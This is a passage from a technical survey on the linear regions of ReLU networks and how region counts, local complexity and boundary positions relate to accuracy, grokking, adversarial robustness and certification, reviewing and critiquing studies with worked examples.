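Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, examined how similar the regions' affine maps are. They trained four networks on MNIST and found that fewer than 1% of images shared a region with another image. They grouped the affine maps for each of the ten outputs into a few clusters, and replaced each image's maps with the averages of the nearest clusters. With ten clusters per output, an Inception network's test accuracy fell from 99.1% to 96.6%, while a 152-layer ResNet's fell from 98.9% to 81.7%, so how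 redundant the maps are depends on the network.

These accuracies somewhat overstate the redundancy, because choosing the nearest cluster requires the image's original affine map, so the choice carries some information about how the network would have classified the image. MNIST is also an easy test, since a single affine map per output gave 86.8% accuracy for the smallest of the four networks.

### Why a correlation is weak evidence

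One of Novak and colleagues' experiments used networks with 100 to 3,000 neurons per layer and 2 to 20 layers. If a network of N neurons has about N²/2 regions on a plane, as in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the largest network would have 90,000 times as many regions as the smallest. Muthivhi and van Zyl found a tenfold difference between training methods. In a study that mixes such different network sizes, region count and test accuracy may be correlated only because larger networks are more accurate.

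Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the relationship between region count and accuracy in their self-supervised networks as almost linear, but their plots include successive epochs from the same training runs. Region count and accuracy can both rise during training without either affecting the other.

Networks of the same size that are trained for the same time can still differ in other ways, such as whether their training used labels. Muthivhi and van Zyl's tables cover seven training methods, all with the same main network for each dataset and 100 epochs of training. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between final region count and accuracy is 0.61 on MNIST and 0.64 on Fashion-MNIST. The use of labels could explain this correlation, because the three methods that use labels have the highest accuracies on both datasets, and among the four self-supervised methods the correlation is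 −0.4 on both. Seven methods are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and the estimate from four is even less reliable.

Researchers disagree on whether more regions are better. Muthivhi and van Zyl consider it an advantage that self-supervised networks need fewer regions, while the architecture scores and the regularization method described next are based on the assumption that more are better.

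### Scoring untrained networks

Architecture search is the automatic search for a good network design. Training every candidate is expensive, so Joe Mellor and colleagues proposed in 2021 to score candidates before any training, using their activation patterns. *FreeREA* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. Give the network random weights and feed it a batch of 64 images.
2. Record each image's activation pattern as a string of ones and zeros.
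3. For each pair of images, count the neurons that are in different states.
4. Put the number of neurons in the same state for each pair into a 64 × 64 table, and take the logarithm of the table's determinant.

The determinant is zero if two images have the same pattern and grows as the patterns become more different. According to *DAS* (2022), the idea is that a network that distinguishes inputs well before training has a better chance of high accuracy afterward. The score measures how far apart the regions of 64 particular images are, by the number of neurons that differ, and does not count regions.

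Researchers test such scores on benchmarks of already trained networks. *Trainless Model Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2021) uses a benchmark of 15,625 architectures. Each of its 500 runs draws a random sample of them, picks one by its score and looks up its accuracy. *FreeREA* reports a positive correlation between the activation pattern score and test accuracy.

Part of this correlation could come from size, because the score increases with the number of neurons. With two images and N neurons, of which k are in different states, the determinant is k(2N − k). If 10 of 100 neurons differ, the determinant is 1,900, and if 50 differ, it is 7,500. Doubling the network to 200 neurons while keeping 10% different gives 7,600, so a larger network can get a higher score without distinguishing the images any better. For 64 images, doubling the number of neurons while keeping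 the same percentages different adds about 44 to the logarithm. We therefore can't tell from a positive correlation with accuracy whether the score is any better than a neuron or parameter count without comparing architectures of equal size.

Chen and colleagues' TE-NAS combines the number of linear regions with a measure of how easily gradient descent can train the network. *ISNAS-DIP* (2021) calls these two indicators expressivity and trainability. If the combined score works well, the reason may be trainability rather than the number of regions.

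*Neural Architecture Search* (2023) notes that Mellor and colleagues' score works only for ReLU networks, which limits it to convolutional architectures. Labeling neurons by the sign of their pre-activations would extend the score to GELU transformers, but the results from convolutional networks give no reason to expect it to rank transformers correctly.

### Adding regions during training

A more direct test is to increase the number of regions deliberately and see whether accuracy rises. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) does this with a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes large pre-activations on the training data. The penalty is stronger in earlier layers and fades to zero by the end of training.

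Within a region of the earlier layers, a neuron's pre-activation is an affine function z = a·x + c, so the neuron's boundary is |z|/|a| away from the input x. If a stays the same, a smaller |z| brings the boundary closer. Wei and colleagues prove that, barring exact coincidences, each additional boundary that passes through a small neighborhood of x adds at least one region there.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the penalty adds regions, because training can also shrink a. Dividing a first-layer neuron's weights and bias by ten makes its pre-activations ten times smaller without moving its boundary. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the boundaries and the data in a small network trained with the penalty, and found that the boundaries had moved closer.

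They tested the method on three sets of points in the plane, using small networks with and without skip connections and batch normalization. Exact counting showed that the penalty increased the number of regions. The networks also learned faster and had higher test accuracy for most of training. This is the best evidence that adding regions can improve accuracy, but smaller pre-activations also change the size of the network's outputs and gradients, which alone could speed up training.

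On ImageNet, Wei and colleagues trained three convolutional networks with the penalty. It raised accuracy early in training for all three, but left their final accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Keeping the penalty at full strength throughout training lowered their final accuracy. Wei and colleagues did not count regions in these networks because it would have taken too much computation, so we don't know whether the penalty added any. Milkert and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with built-in extra regions followed the same pattern.

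### Evidence from transformers

No one appears to have trained a range of transformers, counted the regions near their data and compared the counts with test performance. Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer an indirect argument that language models reason better when their MLP blocks have more regions available:

1. By Zaslavsky's formula, a block with a given number of neurons has more regions when its input varies in more dimensions.
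2. If the attention heads attend to more tokens, their combined output can vary in more dimensions.
3. More heads or more context therefore give the MLP block more regions to work with, so that it can approximate more complicated functions.

The third step is misleading for a trained model because its MLP blocks have the same number of regions for every prompt. With more context, the tokens' vectors can at most reach more of those regions.

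Cosentino and Shekkizhar counted regions in a one-block model that approximated a sine curve, and the count increased with the number of heads and the context length. For the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they instead estimated the input's dimension by counting the attention weights above 0.1. They took about 300 questions that the models had answered incorrectly from GSM8K-Zero, a question set based on grade-school math problems, and added one to ten worked examples to the prompt. The more the estimate increased in the last layer, the more often the model answered correctly. The estimate also rose in the first layer but did not predict correct answers there.

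When Cosentino and Shekkizhar gave the smaller model random tokens or scrambled examples, the estimate in the last layer rose much less or even fell, and the model answered about 40% of the questions correctly. It had previously answered all of them incorrectly, so changing the prompt could only raise the score. Relevant examples could also attract more attention and help the model answer without regions playing any part. Cosentino and Shekkizhar leave open how their account relates to generalization. The Llama 3 experiments can't show that regions matter, because these models use SwiGLU and have no linear regions to count.

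Wei and colleagues also tested their penalty on ViT-B/16, an image transformer with smooth activations. As with the convolutional networks, accuracy with the penalty was higher early in training and about the same or slightly higher at the end. They do not attribute this to regions, since their theorems apply only to piecewise linear networks. The penalty pushes pre-activations toward zero, where GELU curves most, so it may make the transformer more nonlinear near the data. One could test this with a measure such as absolute deviation, without counting regions.

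## Region density around the data during training

A region count over a long line or a whole plane includes large areas with no realistic inputs. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, instead counted region boundaries close to individual inputs throughout very long training runs. They report that boundaries become denser around the data and later thin out, and that around this time networks begin to resist adversarial examples. Two of their experiments used transformers, and later researchers have repeated the measurement on larger ones.

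### Counting boundaries near an input

Humayun and colleagues call their measure local complexity. For an input x, it works as follows:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another and mark two points on each, at distance r on either side of x. The 2P points form a cross.
2. Compute each first-layer neuron's pre-activation at every point of the cross. If it is positive at some points and negative at others, the neuron's boundary runs between them, so count that neuron.
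3. Pass the points through the layer and repeat step 2 for the next layer, using the points' new positions.
4. Add up the counts over all layers.

Most of their experiments used P = 25 and r = 0.005, and averaged the result over at least 1,000 inputs.

Local complexity can be computed by hand for the three-neuron network from the first section, whose boundaries are x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. Around the input (0.3, 0.6) with r = 0.2, a cross along the axes has the points (0.5, 0.6), (0.1, 0.6), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.4). The first two neurons are on at all four points, so they don't count. The third neuron's pre-activations are 0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.3, so it counts because its sign changes. If a second layer computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2), its neuron is off at all four points, and the local complexity is 1.

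The local complexity depends on the radius. With r = 0.5 it is 2, because the cross also straddles the line x = 0, and with r = 0.05 it is 0. It also depends on the direction of the arms. The line x + y = 1 is about 0.07 from the input. A cross with r = 0.08 misses this line if its arms lie along the axes, but intersects it if the cross is turned by 45 degrees.

Errors can also build up with depth, because the method follows only the points of the cross and a layer can fold the space between them. For example, with an input of 0.5 and r = 0.3, Telgarsky's tooth equals 0.4 at both ends of the cross and 1 in the middle. A later neuron that switches when the tooth passes 0.5 has two boundaries inside the neighborhood, and the method misses both. Humayun and colleagues found that layers of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 distorted large crosses almost exponentially with depth, but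 distortion stayed low for r up to 0.014.

As a check, they compared local complexity with exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 points during the training of a small MNIST network. The two curves had a similar shape. The choice of radius r usually made little difference to that shape, although in their shallowest network the final drop appeared only with a larger r.

### Three phases

The typical experiment trained a four-layer ReLU network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the images first fell, then rose until roughly the point where the network fitted all its training images, and began falling again after about 10,000 steps. During the rise, it could be higher around training images than around test images. The first fall depends on the initial weights and disappeared when Humayun and colleagues multiplied them all by eight.

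In the last phase, local complexity also fell around random points drawn from the same range as the data, so the region boundaries had to be somewhere that none of these probes covered. SplineCam pictures of planes through three training images showed many of these boundaries crowded along the decision boundary. In the network with enlarged initial weights, two areas near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions late in training, while two areas of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration.

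This makes sense for a classifier, since its output has to change quickly between classes and can stay almost constant elsewhere. They say they don't know why it happens so late.

Ordinary training runs show parts of the same pattern. In Muthivhi and van Zyl's experiments, one supervised method increased the number of regions in a plane near MNIST images by 137% in the first ten epochs, and the number then fell slowly from about the 20th epoch. The self-supervised methods SimCLR and MoCo kept adding regions throughout training, so the late decline may depend on the training objective.

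### Grokking and delayed robustness

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. Humayun and colleagues add a second kind, delayed robustness, in which test accuracy levels off at the usual time but accuracy on adversarial examples rises much later.

Humayun and colleagues made the adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping the change to every pixel below a limit ε. The MNIST network began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 steps, as its local complexity started to fall for the second time. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist them at about the same step, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked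 images as on ordinary ones. Similar delays appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They report that the second fall in local complexity always began before the delayed improvement did.

They also changed the training setup to see when robustness would appear.

| Change | Network and data | Robustness appears |
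|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| The same increase with random labels | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
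| Adding batch normalization | ResNet-18 and a convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Much later or never |

Random labels mainly lengthened the second phase. With more labels to memorize, local complexity rose for longer before falling. But in Qi and colleagues' much smaller networks, region counts collapsed when there were too many random labels to fit.

Batch normalization keeps boundaries near the data because it subtracts each neuron's average pre-activation over the batch. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations on three images are 4, 5 and 6. The neuron is on for all three, so its boundary lies to one side of them. After the subtraction the pre-activations are −1, 0 and 1, and the boundary passes through the middle of the images. Subtracting the average, rather than any other constant, minimizes the mean squared distance between the batch and the boundary, although a learned offset can move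 the boundary afterward. Local complexity was higher with batch normalization, and in a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet it kept rising throughout training.

Humayun and colleagues had to remove batch normalization from the ResNet-18 to get their result, but they write that modern, high-performing networks almost universally use it. This seriously weakens the "always" in their paper's title. It also means good test accuracy doesn't require region migration.

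### The two transformer experiments

The first transformer learned modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 11 as the divisor, 5 + 9 gives 3. The model used GELU, so Humayun and colleagues counted sign changes in the pre-activations of its MLP layers. Local complexity fell during the delayed jump in test accuracy, as in the ReLU networks. But the task has very few possible inputs, only 121 with a divisor of 11, and the points between them don't correspond to any question.

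The second was a GPT-style model, also with GELU, that had 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. A character can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the attack changed the embeddings, the vectors that represent characters inside the model, by up to 0.03 in each coordinate. Local complexity began its second descent before test accuracy peaked, and it kept falling while accuracy under attack rose. A version with 12 layers became robust sooner than one with 6.

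Humayun and colleagues also mapped local complexity for each of the 12 MLP blocks on a plane through three training points in embedding space. After 197 steps, near the peak of the second phase, local complexity was very high, especially close to the training points. After 372,759 steps, the high values were away from those points, most clearly in the later blocks.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one small model on each of two tasks. The second comparison also spans almost the entire training run, during which nearly everything else about the model changed. The counts cover only the MLP blocks, and with GELU a sign change is not a boundary between two affine functions. An attacker who can only type text could not produce most of the altered embeddings.

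The probe and the attack also have fixed sizes, so if training makes the embeddings ten times longer, a cross with r = 0.005 and an attack with ε = 0.03 become ten times smaller relative to them. Local complexity and the success of the attack could then both fall even if the model treats actual text the same way. Scaling r and ε to the length of the embeddings would test for this.

### Massive activations in larger transformers

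Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated these measurements on a wider range of models: a fully connected network with residual connections, a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, two image transformers, a Shakespeare GPT and the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. They used AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks. In all of them, local complexity fell as resistance to the attack rose.

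They link both to massive activations, a handful of coordinates in a model's internal vectors that grow far larger than the rest. For example, the input (2, 1) lies exactly on the boundary of a neuron with weights (0.5, −1) and no bias, because 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. If the first coordinate grows to 200, the pre-activation becomes 99 and the input is about 89 away from the boundary. A large enough coordinate therefore moves the input away from every neuron's boundary, provided that no neuron's weight on that coordinate is too small compared with its other weights. Fahradyan and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with residual connections, but their proof leaves out attention and normalization.

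Local complexity still fell in their transformers despite normalization, but normalization changes the explanation. Dividing (200, 1) by its length gives about (1, 0.005), which is less than half a unit from the boundary, and shrinks any small perturbation of the original vector by a factor of 200. Local complexity in a transformer may therefore fall mostly because the probe shrinks, the same scale problem as with longer embeddings.

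To test whether massive activations are the cause, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero in three trained transformers and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random coordinates. Consistency in the table is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
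|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer (ViT Tiny) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Shakespeare GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

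Zeroing the largest coordinates raised local complexity and lowered consistency in every model, while zeroing random coordinates had little effect. This is the most direct intervention on a transformer so far, but it also damaged the models. The GPT lost more than half of its accuracy, and a badly damaged model could easily change its predictions under attack for reasons unrelated to boundaries. Earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues cite found that replacing massive activations with their average value barely affects performance. Repeating the experiment with constants other than zero might separate the effect on boundaries from the damage to the model.

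The Pythia results also differ from those of the smaller experiments in two ways. The robustness that emerged was slight, since even the intact 160M model kept only 6.6% of its predictions under attack. Local complexity also fell relatively early in the 1.4B model's training, whereas in the smaller experiments robustness came long after accuracy had leveled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect that the much larger training set sped up the process, which would fit the MNIST result that robustness came earlier with more images. If so, there may be little delay to explain in large language models.

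### Local complexity, steepness and the size of the weights

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, set out to explain these observations mathematically. They define local complexity differently. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, and measure the average amount of region boundary per unit of volume around each input, then average over the data. This gives approximately

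the sum over all neurons of the average of |∇z(x)| × ρ(z(x))

where z is the neuron's weighted sum without its bias, |∇z| is the steepness of z, and ρ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the neuron switches. The sum includes only neurons that can affect the output at x. Hanin and Rolnick's formula for crossings along a line has the same form.

For one neuron with weight 1, threshold 1 and σ = 0.1, the density of boundaries is about 4.0 at x = 1, 0.54 at x = 0.8 and almost zero at x = 0.5. The measure is high near the boundary, as it should be, but the formula also includes steepness. Patel and Montúfar found that dropping ρ, which leaves only the steepness of the neurons, still gave a map that looked much like the network's actual regions.

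Their main theorem connects local complexity to what they call total variation, which is the average size of the gradient of the network's output over the data. Leaving out terms that are usually small, it is

total variation ≤ M / (c × L) × local complexity

where L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and M is the greatest steepness of the part of the network that follows any given layer. If M stays the same, low local complexity forces the output to be nearly flat around the data. For a network with a single input, they also prove that a sufficiently low total variation rules out adversarial examples near a confidently classified point.

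M changes during training, though. In a four-layer MNIST network with initial weights twice the standard size, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training while robustness rose. With standard initial weights, local complexity still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute the increase to a larger M and say their theory does not fully describe such cases.

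That experiment is limited evidence that local complexity predicts robustness better than gradient size, because doubling a network's outputs doubles its gradient without changing its predictions. A fairer test would compare local complexity with the gradient relative to the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up.

In a second result, Patel and Montúfar state that local complexity is at most a constant times the representation cost raised to the power L. The representation cost of a function is the smallest total weight size with which a network of a given architecture can compute it. The bound can't hold in general as stated, because two networks can compute the same function and have different local complexity. For example, max(0, x − 1) and 0.1 × max(0, 10x − 10) are the same function, so their representation cost is the same, but with σ = 0.1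 the local complexity at x = 1 is about 4 for the first and 40 for the second. The weaker claim that small weights limit local complexity is safe, because small weights keep the neurons' slopes small.

This suggests why weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, might lead to region migration. In Patel and Montúfar's experiments with a one-hidden-layer network, stronger weight decay made the late drop come earlier, but in Humayun and colleagues' MNIST experiments it delayed robustness. The two studies used different networks and definitions, and neither shows which result is typical.

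Their theory also relates local complexity to the number of dimensions in which each layer's output can vary around an input. In a task with random Gaussian data, both quantities fell together during training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer. On MNIST the relationship was more complicated.

### Whether migration causes grokking

Region migration can't be necessary for delayed generalization, because linear models, which have no region boundaries, also grok. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) observed grokking in a linear classifier and found that it disappeared without a penalty on large weights. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can happen in ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty.

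Weight size does not explain every case either. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which a network learned modular addition without weight decay, and its weights grew while it generalized. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes another common account, in which a network first fits the data almost as a linear model would, with little change to its internal features, and only later learns features that generalize. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that a network's internal representations concentrate in fewer dimensions before it generalizes, and that this signal held up in a comparison that controlled for weight size. Patel and Montúfar's result on dimensions suggests that local complexity could fall as a side effect of such a change. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms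 for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for each explanation depends on the task, architecture and training settings.

The most direct challenge comes from *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers. They argue that the cause of grokking lies in the network's Jacobian, its table of derivatives. They call a network aligned at an input if every row of its Jacobian there is a multiple of that input, so that only the part of a perturbation that points along the input changes the output. They prove that a piecewise affine network is aligned at the training data if it minimizes its training loss under a limit on the size of its Jacobians and the constant part of its affine map is zero at those points.

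The next experiments added a penalty on the size of the Jacobian during training. On MNIST, in a setup designed to produce grokking, the network reached 85% test accuracy in about 7.6 times fewer steps than with weight decay alone, or 1.7 times fewer with a different loss function. Deliberately keeping the Jacobian large prevented the jump in test accuracy. In a convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, robustness improved with the penalty but declined over training with weight decay alone, which is another exception to "always".

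These experiments change gradient size directly and produce the predicted effects. Nobody appears to have run similar experiments on the position of boundaries. However, in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the penalty sped up grokking only when Walker and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed. They suggest that the transformer normally solves the task with an algorithm that alignment does not help it find.

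Other results limit how widely these accounts apply. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) tested whether deeper networks grok sooner. Four of five two-layer runs grokked, no four-layer runs did, and three of five eight-layer runs did with added skip connections and normalization. These runs measured test accuracy, so they don't contradict the finding that deeper networks become robust earlier in training, but they show that a single comparison of depths can mislead.

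The case for region migration is better for delayed robustness. Local complexity's second descent preceded robustness in Humayun and colleagues' experiments, and a fall in local complexity accompanied robustness in every architecture that Fahradyan and colleagues tried. Migration still may not be the cause, since a slow change in the weights could reduce local complexity early and affect robustness only after it had gone far enough. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) makes the related objection that existing work does not adequately explain why measures of this kind track grokking. Testing the causal claim would require moving boundaries away from the data while holding the margin and the gradient fixed, then attacking the network. An easier check would be to apply a Jacobian penalty to a network with batch normalization, which keeps boundaries near the data. If the network became robust while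 its local complexity stayed high, migration would not be necessary for robustness either.

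## Region boundaries and adversarial examples

Humayun and colleagues' results on delayed robustness suggest that a network resists attacks better once region boundaries have moved away from the data. Hanin and Rolnick sketched a geometric reason to expect this in 2019. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. Two inputs in the same linear region get the same affine map, so they are unlikely to get different classes.
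2. An adversarial example therefore usually lies across a region boundary from the original input.
3. The farther away the nearest boundary is, the larger the change an attacker needs, so large regions make a network robust.

The argument is flawed because a single affine map can assign inputs to several classes, as Zhang and Wu found, and because crossing a region boundary often changes very little.

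### The distance to the nearest boundary

As in Wei and colleagues' analysis, the distance to one neuron's boundary is the size of its pre-activation z divided by its slope. The distance from an input x to the nearest boundary of any neuron is therefore

the smallest value, over all neurons, of |z(x)| / |∇z(x)|

For the three-neuron network and the input (0.3, 0.6) from the previous section, the ratios are 0.3, 0.6 and about 0.07. The smallest is the distance to the line x + y = 1.

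Hanin and Rolnick computed the distance to the nearest region boundary for 10,000 random points with the same average and spread as MNIST images, using fully connected networks and averaging over 12 runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network of N neurons. Real training or test images gave similar results. With 192 neurons, the average distance is about 0.002 to 0.008, while a digit image is about 9 away from a blank one. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. For random weights, they prove that the average distance is at least a constant divided by N.

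If this distance determined robustness, a network with ten times as many neurons would be about ten times easier to attack. But in Humayun and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, wider networks became robust sooner.

### One region is enough for an attack

A linear classifier has one linear region that fills the whole input space, so it has no region boundaries, but a small change to the input can still change its prediction. Suppose a classifier takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, has weights that are all 1, and chooses between two classes by whether the weighted sum plus a constant is positive. If the result for some image is 10, lowering every input by 0.013, about 1% of the pixel range, lowers the result by 784 × 0.013, or about 10.2, and flips the class.

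The distance to the class change is the margin divided by the slope. For straight-line distance, the slope is the length of the weight vector, √784 = 28, so the distance is 10/28, or about 0.36. If the attacker can change every input by the same small amount, the slope is the sum of the weights, 784, so a change of about 0.013 per input is enough. An ImageNet classifier can have 150,528 inputs, and with the same weights and margin, a change of 0.00007 per input would be enough. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) makes the related point that a linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives the distance to the nearest class change, but isn't robust if that distance is tiny.

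Random deep networks have the same weakness. If a weight vector w points in a random direction in d dimensions, |w·x| is usually only about |w||x|/√d. Moving x by about |x|/√d is then enough to change the sign of w·x. For 784 inputs, that is 1/28 of the length of x. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar result for random ReLU networks of fixed depth, provided no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. With high probability, a step of at most a constant times |x|/√d along the gradient reverses the sign of the output. The gradient can jump at every region boundary the step crosses, but the total change is small compared with the gradient itself.

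*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. It also covers smooth activations, so adversarial examples exist in networks without region boundaries. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason.

Nearby boundaries also don't make an input vulnerable. Brau and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is at most 1. For one CIFAR-10 image, the ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network's prediction provably can't change within a distance of about 0.24. This guaranteed distance is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz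 constant, so the network's margin is only about 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ResNet's. The formula doesn't depend on the number or positions of the regions, so it would hold even if a boundary passed right next to every image.

### Certificates that include slope and margin

Region geometry gives valid guarantees if the calculation includes the slope and the margin. For each input, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compute the distance to the nearest region boundary and the distance at which the class would change if the affine map of the input's region applied everywhere. The predicted class can't change within the smaller of the two distances. If the distance to the class change is smaller, it is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

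Suppose the three-neuron network assigns one class when its output f is above 1 and another when it is below. At (0.3, 0.6), f is 1.5 and its gradient is (1, 2), so the nearest point where the class changes is (0.2, 0.4), which is in the same region and 0.5/√5, or about 0.22, away. The nearest region boundary is about 0.07 away, so the guarantee is 0.07. This is correct but only about a third of the distance to the class change.

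Croce and colleagues also used the two distances in a training penalty, which applies when a training image is too close to a region boundary or to a class change. The table gives results for their convolutional networks against attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacked accuracy is the share of images the network classified correctly despite every attack they tried, and the certified accuracy is the share for which they proved that no such attack works. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

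| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attacked | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 26.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.2% | 97.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 98.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Region and margin penalty | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
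| Penalty plus adversarial training | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made the MNIST network resist nearly all attacks but did not make its robustness provable. The penalty made it possible to prove robustness for almost all the images on which the attacks failed.

These results alone don't show whether the larger regions or the larger margins helped. To separate the two effects, Croce and colleagues trained other networks with only the margin part of the penalty. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, adding the region part raised the average distance they could certify from 0.35 to 0.69, but the average distance at which an attack succeeded stayed at 1.69. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the region part always raised the certified distance, while the distance found by the attack rose in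 three, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Larger regions therefore made robustness easier to prove, but there is no consistent evidence that they made the networks more robust.

Distant boundaries make proofs easier because most neurons stay in the same state for every allowed change to the input. On 1,000 images, an exact solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary MNIST network and settled about 1% of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it ran for 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

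Robust training can also keep neurons from switching, even without an explicit penalty on regions. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that several robust training methods left a large share of neurons provably unable to switch under small changes to the input. Distant boundaries and robustness could therefore be correlated because robust training produces both.

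The certificate from a single region also works less well in more complicated networks. With the penalty, it gave the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for 99.97% of test images in a one-layer network that recognized traffic signs, but for at most 0.09% in the convolutional networks on any of the three datasets Croce and colleagues report.

### Searching neighboring regions

The guarantee improves if the calculation continues into neighboring regions. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, do this with an algorithm called GeoCert:

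1. Start in the region that contains the input and compute the distance to each of its sides.
2. Put the sides in a queue, nearest first.
3. Take the nearest side from the queue. If the class changes there, stop, because its distance is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.
4. Otherwise, add the sides of the region beyond it to the queue and return to step 3.

The search can stop early and still give a valid guarantee, since no adversarial example is closer than the latest side it took from the queue. Jordan and colleagues tested it on networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. For a network with 40 neurons, the nearest adversarial example was 1.607 away on average, and finding it took about 22 seconds per image. If Hanin and Rolnick's range also applies to this network, the nearest region boundary was only about 0.01 to 0.04 away. The search would then have to go at least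 40 times as far, past boundaries that don't change the class, to reach the adversarial example.

Fast-Lip, which uses bounds on the network's slope, took about 0.01 seconds and gave a guaranteed distance of 1.319, or 82% of the exact value. When Jordan and colleagues instead limited the change to each pixel, Fast-Lip's guaranteed distance was 71% of the exact value. In these networks, margin and slope are therefore enough to prove most of the distance that an exact search over regions can prove.

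GeoCert has to visit every region closer than the nearest adversarial example. If 100 boundaries in general position cross one another near an image with at least 100 pixels, they create 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. Jordan and colleagues also offer a version that uses steepness to postpone regions where the class is unlikely to change soon. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) searches the network hierarchically to visit fewer regions. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) avoids GeoCert's slow optimization problems and reports running 100 to 10,000 times faster.

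### Certification in 2026

According to Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), certification is now mature for piecewise linear networks. But the main tools have changed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won the latest contest between such tools. It computes linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron that hold for every allowed input, and carries them through to the output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. A neuron that stays on one linear piece for every allowed input needs no approximation, so region boundaries still affect how hard a network is to check.

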